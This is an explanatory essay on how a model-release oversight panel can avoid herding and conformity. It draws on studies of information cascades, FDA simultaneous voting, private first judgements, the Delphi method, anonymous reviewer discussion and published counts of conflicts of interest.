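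Scoring should reflect how serious each mistake is. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes counting false "safe" and false "unsafe" decisions, weighted by seriousness, as one possible measure of an AI safety judge's reliability. A company could score human reviewers the same way. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* recommends trying out the questions first and giving them to novices. If novices do as well as the experts, either the test is poor or the experts lack expertise.

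Short yes-or-no tests are unreliable. On ten questions, someone who is right 65% of the time has a 26% chance of scoring at least eight, while someone who is right 80% of the time has a 32% chance of scoring seven or lower. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 37, the first person's chance of passing falls to about 12% and the second's chance of failing to about 11%. The ten-item qualification test for the *SAFETUTORS* annotators, with its 80% pass mark, could screen out people with little skill but could not rank the rest with much confidence.

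Testing is most useful when members differ a lot in accuracy. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's method to panels of AI models answering multiple-choice questions. On the harder of two tests, weighting raised accuracy from 87.0% under majority voting to 88.0% for three similarly strong models, and from 84.2% to 87.8% for seven models of mixed quality. The best single model in the mixed panel scored 88.0%, so weighting did little more than stop the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy.

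A release panel that has no test scores could start by asking every member for a probability or a range and combining the answers with equal weights. It could then score those forecasts as results come in, and introduce unequal weights only if the same people keep doing better.

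## Conformity, speaking order and private first judgements

Equal weights work best when members form their views independently. Speaking in turn often prevents this, because everyone after the first speaker has already heard another opinion. If the first speaker is an expert, the others may have good reason to agree, but the panel then learns very little from their agreement.

### When the expert speaks first

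Suppose again that the release panel's expert is right 80% of the time and the other four members are each right 65% of the time. "Safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand, and each member has looked at different evidence. The members take turns saying which answer they think is more likely. The expert goes first and says "safe".

The second speaker's own evidence points to "unsafe". The expert's answer puts the odds of safety at 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the second speaker's evidence lowers them:

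4 × (0.35/0.65) = 2.15

Odds of 2.15 to 1 mean a probability of about 68%, so the second speaker says "safe". But this person would also have said "safe" if their own evidence had been favourable. The third speaker can work this out, so they learn nothing from the second speaker's answer and face the same choice, as do the fourth and fifth. The panel reaches a unanimous verdict based only on the expert's evidence.

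Economists call this herding, or an information cascade. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (Chan and Markou) cites a 1992 model by Banerjee in which people who sensibly take account of earlier decisions make their own decisions less informative to others. This can happen on a panel even when no member is timid or careless.

The hidden evidence could have changed the answer. Two unfavourable signals would lower the probability of safety from 80% to 54%, and three would lower it to 38%, or 54% if the fourth colleague's evidence agreed with the expert. When the expert is wrong, there is a 56% chance that at least three of the four colleagues have evidence for the right answer that the panel never hears.

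On a small panel with a good expert and four colleagues, the cascade is right 80% of the time, slightly less often than the best weighted vote, which is right 82.4% of the time. With ten colleagues, the cascade's accuracy is still 80%, but the weighted vote's rises to 88%.

A bigger danger is that someone will misread the result, because the minutes would look the same whether five votes for "safe" were independent or part of a cascade. Five independent votes would make the odds of safety about 48 to 1, but five votes in a cascade make them only 4 to 1, because four of them repeat earlier votes and add no evidence. If the panel should release a model only when the odds are better than 10 to 1, as in the earlier example, only the independent votes justify release.

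A panel can prevent this cascade without changing the speaking order by asking for probabilities instead of verdicts. The second speaker would then say 68% with unfavourable evidence and 88% with favourable evidence, so the others could tell which kind the speaker had. Describing the evidence would be better still, because a statement such as "One safety test failed in one language" is just as informative after the expert has spoken as before.

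### Social pressure and the value of an ally

The members in this example say what they believe, but people also agree aloud with answers they know are wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched another line, a task almost everyone got right when alone. The other people in the room were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Participants went along with them on about a third of these trials, although about a quarter never did. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports that some of those who went along admitted afterwards that they hadn't wanted to spoil the experimenter's results or make the others angry.

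When one other person gave the right answer, participants' errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. Errors also fell when that person disagreed with the majority by giving a different wrong answer. On the release panel, a staff member who said only "I'd like to see that result too" might make it much easier for the junior member to persist.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the basic effect, though its size varies. In 1996, Bond and Smith pooled 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 with 210 participants, who gave the wrong answer on 33% of the critical trials. The rate fell to 25% when participants were paid for accuracy.

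People can also move towards a majority that isn't in the room. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge everyday moral dilemmas, showed some of them how Reddit users had voted, without any arguments, and then asked everyone again. Participants who saw the split changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in the control group. When the display also showed how certain each side was, people in the minority tended to hold their position more firmly if their own side was at least as certain as the majority. A confident ally may therefore help a dissenter more than a hesitant one would, although such support would also protect mistaken objections.

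People don't always conform to the majority. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, studied over 6,000 Reddit threads in which the site eventually announced the most popular verdict. Judgements posted after the announcement tended to diverge from that verdict. The study was observational, and people who agreed with the verdict may have seen no reason to post. Unlike most members of an oversight panel, the users were also anonymous and didn't have to keep working together.

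### How expert reviewers influence each other

Experts who make judgements for a living might be less easily swayed than students. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this with 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools, who reviewed 47 research proposals online. Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone. Most then saw invented scores, attributed to other reviewers, that were all higher or all lower than their own, and could revise their score.

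Reviewers who were shown invented scores from other reviewers revised their own 47% of the time, nearly always by one point towards the invented scores. In 30 control reviews, where reviewers saw only their own scores again, nobody changed a score. Since the reviewers didn't know each other's identities, social pressure can't explain much of this, and they seem to have treated the scores as evidence.

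How often reviewers revised their scores varied with their own status. Those in the top tenth for the h-index, a measure of how much a scientist publishes and how often others cite that work, revised about 24 percentage points less often than the rest. Greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain that difference, since a reviewer's h-index had almost no correlation with how far their first score was from the other reviewers' average. Women revised about 13 percentage points more often than men.

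This means senior people can gain influence even when nobody knows who they are. If everyone else moves towards the middle and they stay put, the final scores end up closer to theirs. But the experiment can't show whether reviewers defer more to a senior colleague than to a junior one, because the invented scores were labelled with a discipline, which made no difference, but never with a rank.

Reviewers were also more likely to lower very high scores for a proposal (64% of the time) than to raise very low ones (24%). If safety reviewers behave the same way, a panel member who initially thinks a model is unsafe may be harder to persuade than one who initially thinks it is safe. That would help a minority concern survive, whether or not it was correct.

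*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) found no sign that reviewers at a machine-learning conference followed the first speaker. The organisers took 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion of about half the papers and the least favourable reviewer to open the rest. They then asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in, so that both groups of papers would have a similar mix of participants.

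The requests had the intended effect. On a six-point scale, the reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average initial score of 4.03 in one group and 2.76 in the other. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the group with favourable openers and 25% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). If first speakers swayed their colleagues, the group with favourable openers should have had the higher acceptance rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from eight percentage points fewer acceptances to one point more, so a favourable opener probably helped very little, if at all.

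The trial doesn't refute the cascade calculation, because all the reviewers had written independent reviews and could read each other's before the discussion began, so the first speaker had little left to reveal. The organisers also chose who should open, whereas in ordinary meetings the first speaker is often the most assertive person. In an earlier experiment by Weisband, which Stelmakh and colleagues describe, people picked at random to make the first proposal had much less influence than people who volunteered. The trial is therefore good evidence that speaking order matters little once members have written down their views, but much weaker evidence about a panel that begins with the expert talking.

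Studies of grant review suggest that discussion can create agreement without making decisions more consistent. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites three controlled experiments, by Obrecht, Fogelholm, Pier and their respective colleagues. In all three, separate panels agreed with each other less after discussion than individual reviewers had beforehand. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of hospital care by Hofer and colleagues, in which discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between pairs.

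A panel's consensus may therefore depend a good deal on who its members are. These studies measured consistency, not accuracy, and agreement between panels would also fall if one panel found a real flaw that another had missed. A company could check how consistent its panels are by occasionally giving the same case to two of them.

### Voting at the same time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult new drugs and medical devices. Until August 2007, members voted aloud one after another and explained their votes as they went. When one committee considered the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the first member asked to vote admitted they had hoped not to go first on such a difficult question.

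Members of FDA advisory committees now vote at the same time, without first seeing each other's votes, and explain themselves afterwards. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that the chair draw out every member's concerns before the vote, allow no discussion during it, and have each member's name and vote read aloud soon after. The guidance generally rejects secret ballots because the public should know which expert holds which opinion, including those who dissent.

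In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) compared 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after the change. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions under the old system and 29% under the new one. Since members can also agree because the evidence is clear, they built a statistical model to separate herding from honest agreement. They estimated that around half of panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that this changed about 9% of sequential votes.

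This is far less herding than in the release-panel example, where every colleague follows the expert. FDA committees usually discuss a product for most of a day before voting, so members have already heard much of each other's evidence. By the model's estimate, temporary members were also more likely than regular ones to take account of earlier votes (55% compared with 38%). A company that invites an outsider to a single meeting for an independent opinion should therefore avoid asking that person to vote last.

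Chan and Markou argue that the new system also improved the discussions. Members who expect to hear colleagues explain their votes have less reason to question them beforehand. With simultaneous voting, members can't hear those explanations before casting their own votes, so they need to find out what the others know during the discussion. In transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, members divided the talking time more equally after the change, and the share of questions they addressed to each other by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The discussions also covered more varied topics, which statistically explained about half of the fall in unanimous votes.

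Software measured variety by placing words with similar meanings close together and calculating how widely a meeting's words were spread. A wider spread suggests a broader discussion but doesn't prove that members shared more information the others didn't have.

The committees' recommendations may also have improved. The table shows what happened to drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the most serious safety warning on a drug's label.

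| Later problem | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received a first boxed warning after approval | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Had an existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan describes simultaneous decisions as "more than twice as effective", citing the figures for withdrawals. This claim is too strong, because those figures rest on 11 drugs and newer drugs have had less time for problems to emerge. When Chan and Markou adjusted for time on the market, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs after switching to simultaneous voting, so greater caution doesn't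 explain that fall.

Every committee switched at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. Chan and Markou found similar effects on voting and discussion when they controlled for such conflicts and when they looked only at the three years before and after the change. Simultaneous voting is clearly associated with fewer unanimous decisions, and there is reasonable evidence that it improves discussion but weaker evidence that it makes drugs safer.

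For an oversight panel, a simultaneous vote mainly improves the decision stage, because members can't change their votes to match earlier ones. If Chan and Markou are right, it also helps with voicing and uptake. It takes almost no extra effort, and reading out the names preserves a record of who dissented.

### Who speaks first and who speaks last

Simultaneous voting doesn't stop early speakers from shaping the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings from 1997 to 2005 in which an FDA panel on heart devices split its vote. Members whose seats had them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. Early speakers may have drawn others to their side, so that most of the remaining dissent came from late speakers. The study left out unanimous votes, where the strongest herding would appear.

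One remedy is to let junior members speak first and the expert last. This fixes the voicing stage for the first speaker, who has nobody to defer to yet, but it can also produce a cascade of its own. The table applies different procedures to the release panel, assuming that members follow their own evidence when the odds are exactly even.

| Procedure | Panel is right | If the junior member's evidence contradicts the expert's |
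|---|---|---|
| Expert speaks first, majority decides | 80.0% | The panel never hears it |
| Junior member first and expert last, majority decides | 78.0% | The panel always hears it |
| Private first judgements, majority decides | 81.1% | The panel always hears it |
| Private first judgements, weighted vote | 82.4% | The panel always hears it |

With the junior member first, the first two speakers agree just over half the time. The third and fourth speakers then echo them, because the first two speakers' combined evidence outweighs their own. The expert still disagrees if their own evidence points the other way, but is outvoted four to one. About 12% of the time, the first two speakers are both wrong, and the panel reaches the wrong decision as a result.

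Having the junior member speak first brings out their concern but may hide someone else's. The expert might also give in after hearing four people agree, without realising that two of them were only repeating the others. Going first can also be uncomfortable, and a junior member who doesn't yet know what the expert thinks may give a deliberately vague answer.

Asking the leader to speak last is an easier change. It makes sense when the leader controls pay or promotion, since members can't tailor their answers to an opinion they haven't heard. But they may be able to guess it if the leader has already announced a launch date or asks sceptical questions only about reasons to delay. Speaking last also gives the leader the final word, so it helps if the other members have already recorded their judgements in writing.

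### Writing before talking

A private first judgement is a written view that each member records before seeing anyone else's. It fixes the problem at the voicing stage by getting every opinion onto paper before the expert can influence it. This record is also needed to tell whether a member who later raises no objection was persuaded or just stayed silent. Asch found that participants conformed much less when they could write their answers privately.

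Writing down a verdict too early has a drawback, however, because early preferences are hard to shift, as Faulmüller and colleagues found. Groups also make worse decisions when they exchange preferences before facts. Members should therefore first write down the facts they know and their concerns, then add a provisional probability of safety. The chair can circulate the facts and concerns immediately but withhold the probabilities until the panel has discussed this material.

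The nominal group technique, which Delbecq and Van de Ven developed in the late 1960s, turns this into a full meeting. Miranda (2026), in *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews*, sets out the steps, which a release panel could follow like this:

1. Members write down their concerns alone.
2. The chair displays all of them.
3. Members explain each concern in turn.
4. Everyone votes on the concerns.
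5. Members take turns explaining their votes.
6. They think over what they have heard, then vote again.
7. The chair combines the final votes.

Software teams use a similar method, planning poker, to estimate how much work a task will take. Each person chooses a numbered card, and everyone reveals their cards at the same time. Miranda, a consultant, used cards with no neutral option to assess how a team of software developers worked, and kept managers out of the room. Miranda reports that people who had been at odds began talking and agreed on the problems, but the account covers only one assignment and has no comparison group. In a 1974 experiment, Van de Ven and Delbecq found that nominal groups produced more ideas than groups that only talked, although more ideas don't guarantee a better decision.

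The technique gets members to voice their concerns and helps somewhat with uptake, because the panel must spend time on every item. The panel would list and discuss the junior member's failed test, but could still discard it in the final vote. Going through a long list also takes time.

The stepladder technique brings people into the discussion one at a time. Two members talk first. A third, who has thought about the question alone, then joins them and gives an opinion before hearing theirs. The group continues this way until everyone has joined. Each newcomer has to give an independent opinion, which would prevent a cascade when members voice their views. However, the last person to join faces a group that may already have decided.

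Results for the stepladder technique have been inconsistent. When Rogelberg and colleagues introduced it in 1992, 56% of stepladder groups made a better decision than their best member had made alone, compared with 13% of ordinary groups. In 2008, Winquist and Franz reported several failed attempts to replicate the benefit. Since the technique also keeps members waiting outside the room, it is hard to recommend over a written first judgement.

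The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is better suited to forecasts and probabilities. Experts first research a question and answer it privately, usually with a low, a high and a best estimate. They then see the group's answers and discuss the reasons for any differences. Finally, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser averages these second estimates. The protocol resembles the Delphi method but allows more open discussion.

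Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, first privately and then again after discussion. The group averages were nearly always more accurate than individual forecasts, and discussion improved the averages further. Discussion may have helped partly by exposing different readings of the same question. On a release panel, for example, two members might disagree about whether a model is "safe" only because one of them is thinking of a launch in every language.

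IDEA repairs the voicing stage and also changes the decision stage, because the panel averages its members' estimates, including the minority's. Suppose that four members end up 95% sure a model is safe, while the junior member thinks there is only a 10% chance. They would vote four to one for release. But their average estimate is 78%, well below the roughly 91% that a 10-to-1 standard requires, so the panel would delay. Averaging protects a well-founded minority concern, but it also lets one badly mistaken member hold up a safe model. The chair should therefore ask to see the evidence behind the outlying estimate before accepting such a result.

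## Hiding identities: anonymous discussion and its costs

When panel members write down their first judgements privately, the junior member's concern is recorded. But if the judgements are signed, the others still know that the concern came from the least senior person on the panel, so the obvious next step is to remove the names.

A panel can hide three separate things:

- It can hide members' identities from each other, so that they read arguments without knowing who wrote them. This is anonymous discussion.
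- It can hide from outsiders what each member said or how each one voted.
- It can hide which member has which conflict of interest, such as a bonus that depends on the launch.

A panel can hide members' identities from each other, hide their votes from outsiders, do both, or do neither. FDA advisory committees do neither, since their members know each other and vote on the record. A company's review board might let members see each other's names but publish only its recommendation. Hiding names from colleagues is meant to weaken deference and fear inside the panel, while hiding votes from outsiders removes a reason to perform for them. Evidence for one practice is of little use in judging the other.

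### A trial at an AI conference

The best evidence on anonymous discussion among experts comes from the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Three or four reviewers wrote independent reviews of each submitted paper and then discussed it on a typed forum. A meta-reviewer, similar to an associate editor at a journal, made the final decision.

Rastogi and colleagues randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions in which reviewers either could or could not see who else was reviewing the same paper. After withdrawals, 310 papers had named discussions and 322 had anonymous ones, with 289 reviewers in each group. The researchers counted professors and professional researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as junior.

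To measure influence, they took the 242 papers in each condition that had at least one senior and one junior reviewer, and asked whose initial score was closest to the final decision. This was the reviewer who gave the highest score if the paper was accepted, or the lowest if it was rejected.

| Outcome | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision closest to a senior reviewer | 50% | 40% | 0.04 (for the balance between senior and junior) |
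| Decision closest to a junior reviewer | 25% | 29% | |
| Senior and junior reviewers tied | 25% | 31% | |
| Posts per reviewer per paper | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.051 |
| Posts by junior reviewers | 0.57 | 0.58 | |
| Posts by senior reviewers | 0.40 | 0.49 | |
| Reviewer posted at least once | 34% | 36% | 0.43 |
| Comfort in expressing an opinion (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 3.85 | 0.33 |
| Politeness of posts (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.73 | 0.72 |
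| Papers accepted | 37% | 36% | 0.86 |

Decisions followed senior reviewers less often when names were hidden. The evidence is modest, since it comes from one conference and is the clearest of several results the researchers tested. Senior people also made up slightly more of the reviewers when names were visible (63% compared with 58%), which may explain a small part of the difference. Even with names hidden, decisions followed senior reviewers more often than junior ones, but there were more senior reviewers, so this needn't mean that anyone deferred to them.

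Junior reviewers in the trial posted no more when anonymous, so the trial doesn't support the usual argument that anonymity frees junior people to speak. Reported comfort was, if anything, slightly lower, but only 132 reviewers answered those questions and the difference could easily be chance. Senior reviewers did post more when anonymous. Perhaps they had to argue harder without their reputations behind them, or perhaps they felt freer to admit doubt, but the trial doesn't show which.

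Junior reviewers may have posted no more under anonymity because they had already written full reviews, which put their concerns on the record before either kind of discussion started. If so, anonymity may have affected how reviewers weighed opinions more than whether they voiced them, since reviewers who didn't know which opinion was the professor's had to judge it on its content. Anonymity might have a larger effect on who speaks in a panel that skips private first judgements.

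Meta-reviewers could see everyone's name in both conditions. They may therefore have favoured senior reviewers in both, and hiding names from them too might have reduced senior influence further. The reviewers in the anonymous condition also knew that someone could still hold them to account, which may be why their posts remained as polite as everyone else's. (The politeness measure was rough. A language model scored the posts, and its scores for the same post in different runs had a correlation of only 0.42.)

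Nobody measured whether the decisions were right, because there was no independent way to tell which papers deserved acceptance. If senior reviewers are better judges of papers, the anonymous discussions may have made the conference's decisions worse. Reputation was only weakly related to accuracy in Burgman's workshops, which suggests that any such loss would be small, but those workshops tested factual estimates, not peer review.

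### Does typing do the work of anonymity?

Anonymous discussions nearly always take place in writing, so the effect of hiding names is easy to confuse with the effect of typing. *The Equalization Phenomenon* (Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna, 1991) compared face-to-face meetings with email in groups of one high-status and three low-status members. Face to face, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for a decision, and whoever did so first had more influence than those who followed.

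When the same groups used email, participation became more equal, and high- and low-status members shared the role of first advocate. The researchers hadn't expected the second result. On the release panel, the expert would then be less likely to set the direction of the discussion by speaking first.

The inequality in face-to-face discussion was greatest when the high-status member's expertise was relevant to the decision, so some of the deference may have been sensible. Making a discussion more equal improves it only if the group was listening to the high-status member too much.

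Later experiments didn't reliably reproduce this equalising effect. Neither Weisband and colleagues nor Hollingshead found that computers eliminated the inequality, and Weisband's team thought status labels mattered more than the medium.

But an experiment in which every proposal carried its author's name suggests that the medium matters too. Tan, Wei and Watson (1993), in *Dampening Status Influence Using a Group Support System*, put students in groups of five with a teaching assistant who was secretly following the researchers' script. Each group decided how much to award the plaintiff in a mock lawsuit. Some groups read their proposals aloud while an administrator wrote them on a whiteboard. Others typed them, either in the same room or apart.

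The teaching assistant had less influence in the groups that typed, probably because nobody could hear the assistant's tone of voice. This was still true after the meeting, when the assistant had gone, so typing did more than make people less likely to give way in public. However, the experiment was quite artificial because members took turns and could not speak to each other directly.

The groups that typed also ended with more disagreement. Similarly, *A Study of Collaborative Group Work With and Without Computer-Based Support* found that groups using meeting software participated more equally but took longer to decide and were less likely to reach consensus. This is a drawback for a company that needs a quick decision, but it may be partly a benefit for an oversight panel, which can record any remaining disagreement. Otherwise, the panel may reach consensus because some members gave up.

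Research on anonymity itself gives little reason to expect it to improve decisions. In *Social processes and group decision making*, Postmes and Lea combined the results of 12 independent studies of anonymity in group decision software and found no support for the assumption that it improves performance. Twelve studies is a small number, and an average effect of zero could hide benefits in some groups and harm in others. *Effects of source and participant anonymity* (1998) found that the effects on participation, satisfaction and agreement depended on the kind of anonymity and on whether group members disagreed at the start.

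### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is the oldest widely used form of anonymous expert discussion. It began as a way to forecast technology and is now common in health research, where panels use it to write clinical guidelines. As Speed and Metwally describe it, the method combines anonymous answers, repeated rounds, structured feedback and a statistical summary. A release panel could use it like this:

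1. A facilitator asks each member how likely the model is to be safe, and why.
2. Members answer separately in writing.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. Members read it and answer again.
5. After two or more rounds, the facilitator combines the final answers.

Everyone would learn about the failed test in the first summary, and nobody would need to interrupt an expert to raise it. But anonymity doesn't remove pressure from the majority. The medical reviewers in Teplitskiy's study often moved towards other people's scores without knowing whose they were, and those with the strongest publication records moved least. Over repeated Delphi rounds, a panel could therefore drift towards its senior members' opinions even though nobody knows which opinions are theirs.

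Agreement thresholds can also hide a minority concern. According to Speed and Metwally, consensus in Delphi studies typically requires agreement from 70% to 80% of the panel. On the release panel, four votes out of five would be enough, and the junior member's objection might not appear in the final statement. Speed and Metwally also warn that the search for consensus can remove exceptions and conditions from answers, leaving only general statements. The release panel needs to keep conditions such as "safe except in one language."

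Their own version of the method has a category for conditional consensus, where members may give different ratings but their reasons show that they agree about when a statement holds. If the other four members accepted that the failed test was a reason to withhold the model in one language, the facilitator could record that agreement without anyone having to change their overall rating. The facilitator has to decide which disagreements qualify, which gives them considerable influence over the result.

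Facilitators have such influence in any Delphi study, since they choose how to summarise each member's reasons. A facilitator who writes "one member raised a translation issue" could weaken the concern before anyone else has read it. Circulating members' own words would avoid this but would make those members easier to recognise. Participants also drop out between rounds, and Speed and Metwally cite reports that some Delphi studies lost over 90% of them this way. A five-member board can insist that everyone finishes, but it would probably struggle to run several rounds for every decision.

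### When outsiders can see the votes

People who feel comfortable with their colleagues may still worry about how they look to everyone else. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) studied how this worry affects a committee whose members want to appear competent.

In their model, two members must choose between blue and red on behalf of an observer. Both answers are equally likely to be right. Blue is the default, and the committee chooses red only if both members vote for it. Each member is well informed with probability q and then knows the right answer. Otherwise they have a hint that is right with probability σ. They tell each other which answer their information favours, discuss how good that information is, and then vote. Their reward depends only on how likely the observer thinks they are to be well informed.

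If the observer sees only the decision, the members have the same interests and should share everything they know. They go wrong only if both are poorly informed and their joint guess is wrong:

(1 − q)²(1 − σ)

If the observer can see the whole discussion, nobody wants to admit to having poor information. Nor does anyone want to change their mind, because a well-informed member would never need to. Both members therefore vote for the answer they first announced. When red is right, the committee fails unless both members started out in favour of red, so its chance of error is:

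1 − (q + (1 − q)σ)²

When blue is right, the group makes a mistake only if both members are poorly informed and both hints are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)²(1 − σ)².

Fehrler and Hughes tested this with 132 students in Zurich, setting q at 0.25 and σ at 0.55. The students drew coloured balls from a hidden jar and had to work out which jar it was. The table shows how often the committees were wrong, with the model's predictions in brackets.

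| What the observer sees | Blue is right | Red is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28% (25%) | 26% (25%) | 27% (25%) |
| Decision and votes | 16% (25%) | 46% (25%) | 31% (25%) |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 16% (11%) | 51% (56%) | 33% (34%) |

The model predicted that publishing the votes would do no harm as long as the discussion stayed secret, but committees with published votes behaved much like those that had an observer watching everything. When one member knew that the answer was red and the other had a misleading hint, committees never went wrong in full secrecy, but did so 23% of the time when only the votes were published and 45% of the time when the discussion was public too. The poorly informed member could have avoided these mistakes by deferring to the colleague who knew better.

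Whether publicity helps a safety panel therefore depends partly on what happens when its members disagree. If the panel delays a model unless members vote unanimously to release it, delay corresponds to blue in the experiment. Full publicity there cut the equivalent of releasing an unsafe model from 28% to 16%, but raised the equivalent of delaying a safe one from 26% to 51%. If release is the default and delay needs unanimity, the effect reverses, and with full publicity the panel would release an unsafe model about half the time.

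These were pairs of students whose pay as committee members didn't depend on getting the decision right. People on a release panel presumably care whether the model is safe, which should make them more willing to change their minds in public. But something similar seems to happen on a real committee. Fehrler and Hughes cite Hansen and colleagues' study of the committee that sets American interest rates. Greater transparency made its discussions more scripted, and younger members spoke more like the chairman.

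Alan Greenspan, a former chairman of that committee, worried that publicity would drive honest discussion into unofficial meetings beforehand. If a safety panel moved its discussions this way, its public record would contain little. But an outsider who cannot see the votes may be unable to tell whether an expert objected. A panel could compromise by publishing the reasons on each side and the number of dissenters, but not their names.

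### Publishing how many members have a conflict

Outsiders who know how a member voted may also want to know whether that member had a stake in the result. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) argue in *Anonymous Accountability* that publishing only the number of members with each conflict can work better than the most obvious policy, which is to list each person's conflicts beside their name.

Their model has four steps:

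1. An auditor promises to publish nothing about the experts' conflicts, to publish each expert's conflict by name, or to publish only how many experts have an interest in each answer.
2. Each expert privately receives evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each also has an interest in one of the two answers, and a private cost of going against it.
3. The experts submit sealed answers without consulting each other. Their names stay attached to their answers under all three policies.
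4. The auditor publishes what it promised. The truth later emerges, and the public revises its opinion of each expert's ability.

Experts gain reputation when they follow evidence that goes against their own interests. In a very large panel where almost everyone follows their own interests, this gain is four times as large under secrecy as under named conflicts, and five times as large under published counts.

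Naming an expert's conflict of interest works worst because it gives the expert an excuse. Suppose an expert with shares in the company says a model is safe, and it isn't. People who know about the shares will conclude that almost anyone in that position would have said the same. They learn little about the expert's ability, so the expert loses little by ignoring the evidence. If the conflict is secret, the same mistake looks like poor judgement, and the incentive to follow the evidence is four times as strong.

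When counts are published, the public knows how many experts had an interest in each answer but not which ones, so no individual expert can rely on the excuse. The public can also compare the number of "safe" answers with the number of experts who had an interest in giving them. An unexpected answer from one expert then changes the public's guesses about who has which conflict, which affects how it judges the other experts' answers. This extra effect raises the ratio from four to five.

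Under the paper's formula, counts give a stronger incentive than secrecy only when there are ten or more experts. For a panel of five, the ratio is about 1:4:3.1, so secrecy gives the stronger incentive.

Even on a small panel, though, knowing how many members have each conflict of interest helps outsiders interpret the result. Suppose two members of a five-member panel have an interest in release, three have an interest in delay, and four vote for release. At least two members must have voted against their interests, which makes the result more persuasive. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for any given behaviour by the experts, outsiders learn exactly as much about the right answer from named answers and a count of conflicts as from a full list of who has which conflict.

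Counts also have an advantage if the truth never emerges, as when a panel delays an AI model and nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. Naming conflicts and keeping them secret then provide no incentive at the point where the paper's model compares them, but counts still provide some because experts' answers serve as a check on each other. By the paper's formula, this incentive in a panel of five would be about one and a half times as strong as the one that named conflicts provide when the truth does emerge.

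All of this concerns conflicts rather than credentials. In the model, the public starts with the same opinion of every expert's ability, the experts don't know their own ability, and there is no discussion, so the result is no reason to hide whether a member is a principal scientist or a research assistant.

It may not suit a company's internal board either. If all five members own shares, a count of five identifies everyone. The policy also fails if people already know who has which interest, and they can guess that the product manager wants to launch. A large outside panel with varied funding would fit the model better, if it published the count only after collecting everyone's answers. So far this is a theoretical result, and even in the model, publishing counts doesn't guarantee honesty, because every expert could still follow their own interest.

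### What anonymity costs

Colleagues may recognise each other even when names are hidden. Rastogi and colleagues report that one respondent in the UAI trial described a meta-reviewer who had given away a reviewer's identity in a supposedly anonymous discussion. Well-known researchers have also deliberately revealed themselves to sway a discussion. A company can forbid panel members from identifying themselves, but it cannot easily stop an expert from doing so through a remark such as "when I designed this test".

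Even hiding who is typing is hard when people share a room. In *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), researchers gave groups of four an anonymous message board they could use while they talked. Participants wore headsets and typed on private virtual keyboards, and the software covered everyone's hands with a virtual tabletop so nobody could see who was writing.

On a panel of five, a reader guessing who wrote an anonymous message has only four colleagues to choose from, and the content may narrow this down further. If the chair has announced that the junior member read the results by language, it is obvious who wrote an anonymous message about one language. In a study of meeting software, people guessed who wrote anonymous comments more accurately than chance, but most of their guesses were wrong. They did better if they had received more messages from their colleagues before, so anonymity is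 likely to be weaker on a board that meets every month. Wrong guesses also do harm, because someone else may get the blame for an unpopular objection.

Hiding identities helps less if members can sometimes recognise each other. In the earlier status calculation, hiding both members' credentials raised the junior member's chance of holding firm against the expert from 53% to 63%. If the junior member recognised the expert's writing half the time, that chance would be about 58%.

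Anonymity also conceals who knows what. A member who sees "One safety test failed in one language" with no name attached can't ask its author for details. Panels already tend to discount facts that only one person can vouch for, and they may discount a fact even more if they don't know who that person is. Attaching the test result to the message would help a lot because the others could check it themselves. This works less well for a judgement that depends on experience, such as a chemist's feeling that an answer about toxins is more useful than it looks.

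Anonymity also prevents the panel from giving its expert's vote extra weight. This may be a small loss, since the extra weight added little accuracy in the earlier calculation and did harm when the title was misleading.

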